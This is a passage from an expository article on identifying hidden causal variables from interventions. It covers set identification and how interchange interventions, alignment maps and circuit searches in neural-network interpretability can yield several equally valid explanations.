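The number of interventions needed depends somewhat on the setting. If researchers record the causal variables directly, the worst case requires one intervention fewer. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* shows that one intervention per variable is still necessary and sufficient when the measurements are nonlinear but the hidden system is linear. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per variable is enough even if there are more hidden variables than measurements, but then the noise must not be normally distributed.

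Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow the hidden system and the measurements to be nonlinear, and don't assume that researchers know which variable each intervention affects. With two hidden variables, they need data collected without interventions, one perfect intervention on each variable, and a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences. For larger systems, their proof uses two different perfect interventions on each variable. They recover each variable only up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale.

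Interventions are still needed when the causal graph is known in advance. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), including three developers of TCR (Kekić, Besserve and Schölkopf), study this case in *Causal Component Analysis*. They prove that the data don't determine the hidden variables if a variable with at least one cause in the graph is never intervened on. In the example, we could replace H2 by H2 + cH1 for any number c and adjust the mixing to match. Unless c = 1, H1 still influences the new variable, so knowing the graph has an arrow from H1 to H2 doesn't determine c. If we knew instead that the two variables were independent, only one value of c would be possible. This is why systems without causal arrows need one fewer intervention.

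Interventions that always affect several variables at once can still partly identify those variables. Liang and colleagues consider a chain of three hidden variables, with one perfect intervention on the first and three sufficiently different perfect interventions on the second and third together. They prove that these experiments recover the first variable by itself and the other two at least as a pair, although each recovered member of the pair may be a mixture of both.

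### Finding the level of detail that the experiments support

Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, work out in general which groups of hidden variables the available interventions can separate. They assume perfect interventions and paired measurements of the same case before and after each intervention, but they don't assume that the intervention's targets are known. Each variable's private noise stays the same within a pair unless that variable is intervened on, so only the intervened variables and those downstream of them can change.

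Two variables belong to the same block if exactly the same interventions can affect them. The data determine a coarser causal model in which each block is a single variable, with an arrow between two blocks if there is an arrow between any of their members.

Suppose all four variables of the chain are hidden, and experimenters perform separate perfect interventions on X1 and X2. The intervention on X1 can affect all four variables, so its list of unaffected variables is empty. The intervention on X2 can't affect X1, so its list is {X1}. X1 appears in one list and the other three variables appear in none, so the variables form two blocks, {X1} and {X2, X3, Y}, with an arrow from the first to the second.

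A second theorem by Li and colleagues can identify single variables within a block. It applies to groups of interventions that have the same list. If the interventions in a group all act on exactly one common variable, and that variable is a single number, the data determine it up to a change of scale. In the chain, this identifies X1 and X2. An intervention on X2 gives it a new value that is unrelated to anything before it, whereas X3 and Y still contain their old private noise. Any weighted sum of the three variables in the block that is unrelated to the old values must therefore be a multiple of X2.

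| Separate perfect interventions on | Blocks | Variables also singled out |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | {X1, X2, X3, Y} | X1 |
| X1, X2 | {X1}, {X2, X3, Y} | X1, X2 |
| X1, X3 | {X1, X2}, {X3, Y} | X1, X3 |
| X1, X2, X3 | {X1}, {X2}, {X3, Y} | X1, X2, X3 |
| X1, X2, X3, Y | {X1}, {X2}, {X3}, {Y} | all |

With interventions on X1 and X2, researchers could say that X1 influences something in the group {X2, X3, Y}, but not how X3 and Y are related within it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the experiments on the chain, which used shifts and recorded every variable. But it shows that an incomplete set of interventions can still support a definite claim at a coarser level, and that researchers who know the graph can calculate this level before collecting any data.

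### Set identification

Econometricians call a quantity set identified, or partially identified, when data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Charles Manski did much to develop this idea from the late 1980s onwards. Suppose a survey reaches 100 people, 80 of them answer, and 48 say yes. The share of all 100 who would say yes is between 48 percent, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 68 percent, if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range. Researchers should report the whole range unless they have some reason to believe that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

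We can treat the chain in the same way. Let b be the effect on Y of shifting X3 by one unit, and suppose that we have unlimited data from shifts of X1 and X2 but don't know the equations. The rival system has b = 0 and the chain has b = 1. If a hidden factor may influence both X3 and Y, any other value is possible too. To see this, keep X3 = X2 + U3 and replace the equation for Y with

Y = (1 − b)X2 + bX3 + (1 − b)U3 + U4.

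Substituting X2 + U3 for X3 gives Y = X2 + U3 + U4 for every b, so changing b does not change the data. The hidden factor is U3, which now affects Y directly as well as through X3.

The possible values of b therefore depend on what we assume. In all four rows, we assume the system is linear, with normally distributed noise and no loops.

| Further assumption | Possible values of b |
|---|---|
| none (hidden common causes of X3 and Y are allowed) | any number |
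| no hidden common causes | 0 or 1 |
| no hidden common causes, and faithfulness | 1 |
| X1 and X2 affect Y only through X3 (hidden common causes are allowed) | 1 |

The last row uses X2 as an instrumental variable. Shifting X2 by one unit raises both X3 and Y by one unit. If the whole effect on Y passes through X3, then raising X3 by one unit must raise Y by one unit, even though no experiment has intervened on X3. The effect of shifting X1 or X2 is one unit in every row because the experiments measured it directly.

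ICP already produces a set of candidate coefficients when it keeps those of every invariant model. Peters and colleagues combine the confidence regions of the surviving models, and the combined region contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. For the chain, this region would have two separate parts, one around each surviving list of coefficients. With unlimited data, adding experiments can only remove candidates from the set, so a researcher can report the set now and narrow it later without withdrawing a claim.

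The farmer needs to know which row of the table applies. If water helps the crop only by moistening the soil, as may seem obvious, then b = 1, and mulch that raises soil moisture by one unit raises the yield by one unit. But if half the benefit of water, whether from the pump or from rain, comes from nutrients it dissolves on the way to the roots, then b = ½, and the same mulch adds only half a unit of yield. The irrigation data would be the same in both cases.

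## Does the same ambiguity arise inside neural networks?

Unlike the farmer, researchers who study a trained neural network know its equations and can set its internal variables directly. They still often find several explanations of the same network that pass the same test perfectly. Some of this ambiguity comes from missing interventions, as in the chain. The rest has two other sources, and more interventions don't always help with those.

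### Swapping activations between inputs

An activation is a number that a unit inside the network computes for a given input. To test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm, researchers run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. They then rerun the base input, replacing some activations with their values from the source run. This is an interchange intervention, a kind of hard intervention. The researchers make the corresponding swap in the algorithm by giving one of its variables the source value, then compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

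Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example from addition in *Parasite Features*. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a carry, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The base input is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source input is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If some activation holds the carry, copying its source value into the base run should change the answer from 91 to 81, not 29, because only the carry comes from the source.

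Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A score of 100 percent roughly corresponds to zero consistency loss.

A variable of the algorithm rarely corresponds to a single unit, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. In distributed alignment search, a widely used method, the map is a rotation trained to make the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible.

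### Three layers, one of them replaced

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The network has three successive layers, A, B and C, with one activation each. Here are two networks that would give the right answer for every input:

Network 1:  A = x + y,  B = A,  C = B,  output = C + z

Network 2:  A = x + y,  B = A,  C = B + z,  output = C

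Let the base input be (1, 2, 4) and the source input be (5, 3, 2). Swapping A changes its value from 3 to 8 and the output of both networks from 7 to 12. The algorithm predicts the same output, since 8 + 4 = 12, and it also predicts the result of every other swap of A correctly. These swaps show that A holds S, but they are consistent with placing S at either B or C in the later part of the network, so swapping the other layers gives more information.

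| Layer swapped | Predicted output if S is there | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 10 |

In Network 2, C already holds the total, which is 10 for the source input, so S can't be at C. In Network 1, S passes at all three layers, as it should, because B and C are copies of A.

Unlike the noisy chain, a network is usually deterministic once its input is given, so nothing like the private noise U3 enters between layers. In Network 2, C differs from B only by z, another part of the input. z can act as private noise if the test inputs vary it independently of x and y. If z is 4 in every test input, swapping C also gives 12, and S passes the test at a layer that doesn't hold it. The result therefore depends on the choice of test inputs as well as the choice of activations.

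The other difference is that researchers can replace any activation, so leaving B and C alone is a choice, as it was with the states in the reinforcement-learning simulations. The usual reason is the amount of computation required. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that testing every component takes a number of runs proportional to the number of components, while n neurons form 2^n possible sets. A layer with 768 activations has 2^768 sets, which is too many to test.

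The same small networks can illustrate the three sources of non-uniqueness:

- **Missing interventions.** If researchers swap only A in Network 2, they can't tell whether S is still present at C. Swapping C settles it.
- **Over-flexible maps.** Suppose layer C of Network 2 also has a second activation that stores z and that the rest of the network ignores. A map can then define S at layer C as the total minus z. Swapping this quantity gives 8 + 4 = 12, so S passes at C after all, although the network has already finished adding. No further swap at C can refute this, because the map subtracts z and then adds it back. Researchers have to decide whether to allow such a map.
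- **Real redundancy.** Network 1 contains S three times. More interventions only confirm that all three locations are correct.

### Which of several successive layers?

Mueller and colleagues describe much of interpretability research as a search for mediators among a network's components. A common measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect, which is how much some metric of the output changes when researchers replace the mediator's normal value with another. They think the right type of mediator depends on the purpose. A network has few layers, so testing them all takes little compute, but researchers learn little from a whole layer about how the network encodes anything. Single neurons are more specific, but many respond to several unrelated things. Directions, which are weighted sums of neurons, are often easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many, so researchers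 have to learn them with an extra procedure that can introduce its own errors.

Indirect effects don't distinguish between mediators in an unbranched chain. *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems* (2025) compares such mediators to gates along a water channel and gives them all the same natural indirect effect, which is the change in the outcome when a mediator takes the value it would have under treatment while the treatment itself stays off. A score in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) has the same limitation. It measures how much of an input's effect disappears when researchers freeze one layer at its undisturbed activations. If every signal has to pass through every layer, freezing any complete layer blocks the whole effect, so each layer scores 100 percent.

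*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports this pattern in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tabular data. On a multiplication task, restoring the complete state after any layer recovered about 100 percent of the original output. Restoring smaller blocks of the state did distinguish the layers. The block for the altered input had the largest effect in layers 0 to 4, while the block for the label had almost no effect at first and reached about 100 percent at layer 17, the last one. The ambiguity here came from missing interventions, and finer interventions reduced it. Finer interventions don't always help, since for an inherently global computation, restoring any single block recovered little at any layer.

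A language model that adds three numbers closely resembles the A, B and C example. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. At each layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for seven possible variables: each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

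Each of the three numbers could be swapped separately up to layer 4, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the total passed the swap test, but it also passed perfectly at every earlier layer. This happens because a large enough part of any layer carries everything about the input that matters for the answer. Swapping that part produces the source input's answer, as the hypothesis "the total is here" predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial. Someone who tested only the total could place it at any of the 12 layers.

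The missing interventions in this case were swaps of smaller pieces, and they resolved the ambiguity for the early and late layers. In the layers between, the transition was gradual. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

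Swaps can also locate a value without showing where the network computed it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how a Llama language model calculates with days of the week. Swaps at the last position of the prompt locate the number of days to add at layer 15, with a success rate of 81 percent, and the answer at layer 18. The network could have computed the answer at that position or copied it there from another one, and telling which requires interventions at other positions as well.

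*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses a rule to pick a layer. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, and the experimenters record how often a swap at each layer flips the answer. They fit two flat segments to this curve and report the layer just before the break as the place where the model begins computing the instruction. The rule makes results comparable, but fitting two flat segments always produces a break, even if the true curve is as gradual as the one for GPT-2's addition. The paper also reports the average flip rates on the two sides, which help show how meaningful the break is.

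### Counting all the explanations of a small network

Listing every explanation of a neural network is feasible only if the network is very small. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

One way starts from circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran each circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed XOR without errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

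The other approach starts from an algorithm and searches the network for groups of units that could represent its intermediate steps. In a test with two logical formulas for XOR, both could be placed in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. There were 159 such placements across the two formulas, not counting those that were only narrower versions of others.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros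 from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) don't divide these numbers among the three sources, but the design suggests that all three contribute. The 85 circuits partly reflect real redundancy, since each can perform the task alone. They also partly reflect missing interventions, because a circuit that works alone may not be the part the full network uses, and testing this would require removing it from the full network.

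Each circuit has many readings mostly because unit values can be mapped to truth values in different ways. For example, suppose a unit has the value 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. If values of 1 and above count as "true", the unit is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as "true", it is an AND gate. The rest of the circuit may rule out one reading, but often it doesn't.

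Swapping the same units more times would do little to narrow down the 159 placements, because XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise. Disturbing the units that a placement leaves out might eliminate some of the 159.

### Maps that can align anything

The alignment map is supposed to reveal how a network stores a variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can align practically any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that

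1. there are countably many possible inputs;
2. different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
3. every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
4. the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
5. the network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a layer's activations always contain enough information to recover the input. Under the third, some activation will produce whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table that connects the recovered inputs to the required activation. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

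The same ambiguity arises in neural networks. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With rotations as maps, accuracy for algorithms that compute these equalities was much lower at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier layers hold the equalities. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers, so the apparent location of the equalities depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

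Sutter and colleagues (2025) found the same with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Flexible maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task.

More swaps of the same kind can't solve this problem, since the theorem covers all of them. Swaps with new inputs did help. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low, because the map had partly memorised its examples. This is good evidence against a particular learned map, but it doesn't rule out that another flexible map would generalise. (Not every alignment succeeded, either. An algorithm that simply copies the first vector stayed at about 50 percent even with non-linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues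 (2025) attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they used.)

Linear maps are less flexible, but Sutter and colleagues (2026) show that they can also produce false explanations. A spurious alignment needs two directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that changes the output, but the network doesn't have to connect them.

Suppose one number in a layer records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−2) or a woman (2), and nothing later in the network uses it. The verb is singular if a second number is negative and plural if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Suppose we then replace the man's component along the direction halfway between the two axes with the woman's. This adds 2 to both of the man's numbers, so his state becomes (0, 1) and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes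 it look as if the network uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which a competent model of English would not do.

Sutter and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99 percent of two-digit additions correctly. Rotations had not revealed the carry in this model, but the more flexible maps seemed to. When the researchers deleted the two-dimensional part of layer 20 that supposedly held the carry, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1 percent. They could also use the same kind of map to make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying.

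The ambiguity again comes from the map, but here different interventions do help. Besides the deletion, the researchers moved the layer's state through all positions in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. In both spurious cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction controlled the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. The deletion test isn't conclusive by itself, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The carry could also still exist in Llama in a form that linear maps can't find.

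### Different circuits that do the same job

Redundancy is easiest to study when the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. In four conditions, the words came from different frequency bands, from rarer to more common. A fifth condition mixed the bands. An automatic method searched for a circuit by removing each connection that made little difference to the output. Three searches per condition and model produced 75 circuits.

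The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5 percent of the connections that appeared in either of them, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands. This small but statistically reliable gap could suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently.

Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the circuits used different mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Connections found in only one condition recovered none of it on their own. When added to the connections shared by all conditions, they improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. Only 1 to 2 percent of these single-condition connections appeared in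 all three searches. The same procedure did find two separate mechanisms in small networks that had learned two separate rules, so the tests can detect a real difference.

A researcher who ran the search only once would have had little reason to doubt that the circuit it found was the only one, because removing the circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases. Removal probably had this effect because every circuit contains the shared core, without which the model can't do the task. More interventions helped to identify this core, but they wouldn't identify one correct set of the remaining connections, because several sets work about equally well.

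Redundancy can also make an important component look unimportant. Mueller and colleagues describe attention heads (components that move information between words) that become active only after researchers disable another head. Replacing either head alone may change the output very little. Replacing both can show that the task depends on the pair, but not that one head is the real cause and the other isn't.

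### Restricting the maps, combining tests or accepting several answers

The most direct response to over-flexible maps is to restrict them. Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggest linear maps for variables that researchers have reason to believe the network stores linearly. For other variables, they see no principled way to trade accuracy against simplicity. Allowing only rotations can miss variables that a network uses, but the false carry in Llama shows that relaxing this rule even slightly can be too much.

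Assumptions about the network can have a similar effect. Saulus and colleagues prove that an existing discovery algorithm finds a valid abstraction if many low-level variables perform similar functions, so that a few underlying factors capture their effects. This assumption is plausible for some networks, but passing an interchange test doesn't confirm it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes the abstraction as given and examines which changes of representation leave it valid. Knowing this would let researchers treat some differences between maps as harmless, like a change of units in TCR.

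A second response is to require an explanation to pass several tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) doubt that simplicity is enough, because having one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They would also require a causal justification for whatever the explanation leaves out, which is close to a condition in the stricter definitions of abstraction. Results from the later benchmark by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues support this requirement.

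The details of a test also affect its results. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only those in the circuit, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. The looser version also hid most of the differences between circuits. Combining tests compensates well for missing interventions and can expose a spurious map, but it probably won't eliminate copies that really exist.

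When the redundancy is real, accepting several answers is correct. In Network 1, "S is at B" and "S is at C" are both true. Méloux and colleagues (2025) also consider a broader version of this view, in which an explanation only has to predict or control the network's behaviour. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion with different basic quantities. Whether such an explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. The false carry can be used to change Llama's answers by 10, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how Llama adds.

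Pîslar and colleagues accept several explanations in a more limited sense, by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. If no algorithm fits an input well enough, they assign it a model with no intermediate steps, which is always correct but explains nothing. This lets them explain more inputs less accurately or fewer inputs more accurately. Assigning algorithms by input helps if a network really treats inputs differently, as GPT-2 seems to do in its middle layers, but not if two algorithms fit the same input equally well.

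One can also ask whether two networks work the same way without saying what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they create variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the two networks can't be distinguished this way, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

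The first test used 600 networks with known algorithms, 100 for each of six algorithms. Their task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 within the sorting group as a whole and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

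The method avoids choosing among equivalent descriptions of one algorithm, and it could let researchers study a small network in place of a large one. But creating the variants requires knowing which components don't matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify these components. If a network has many working circuits, a component outside one may belong to another.
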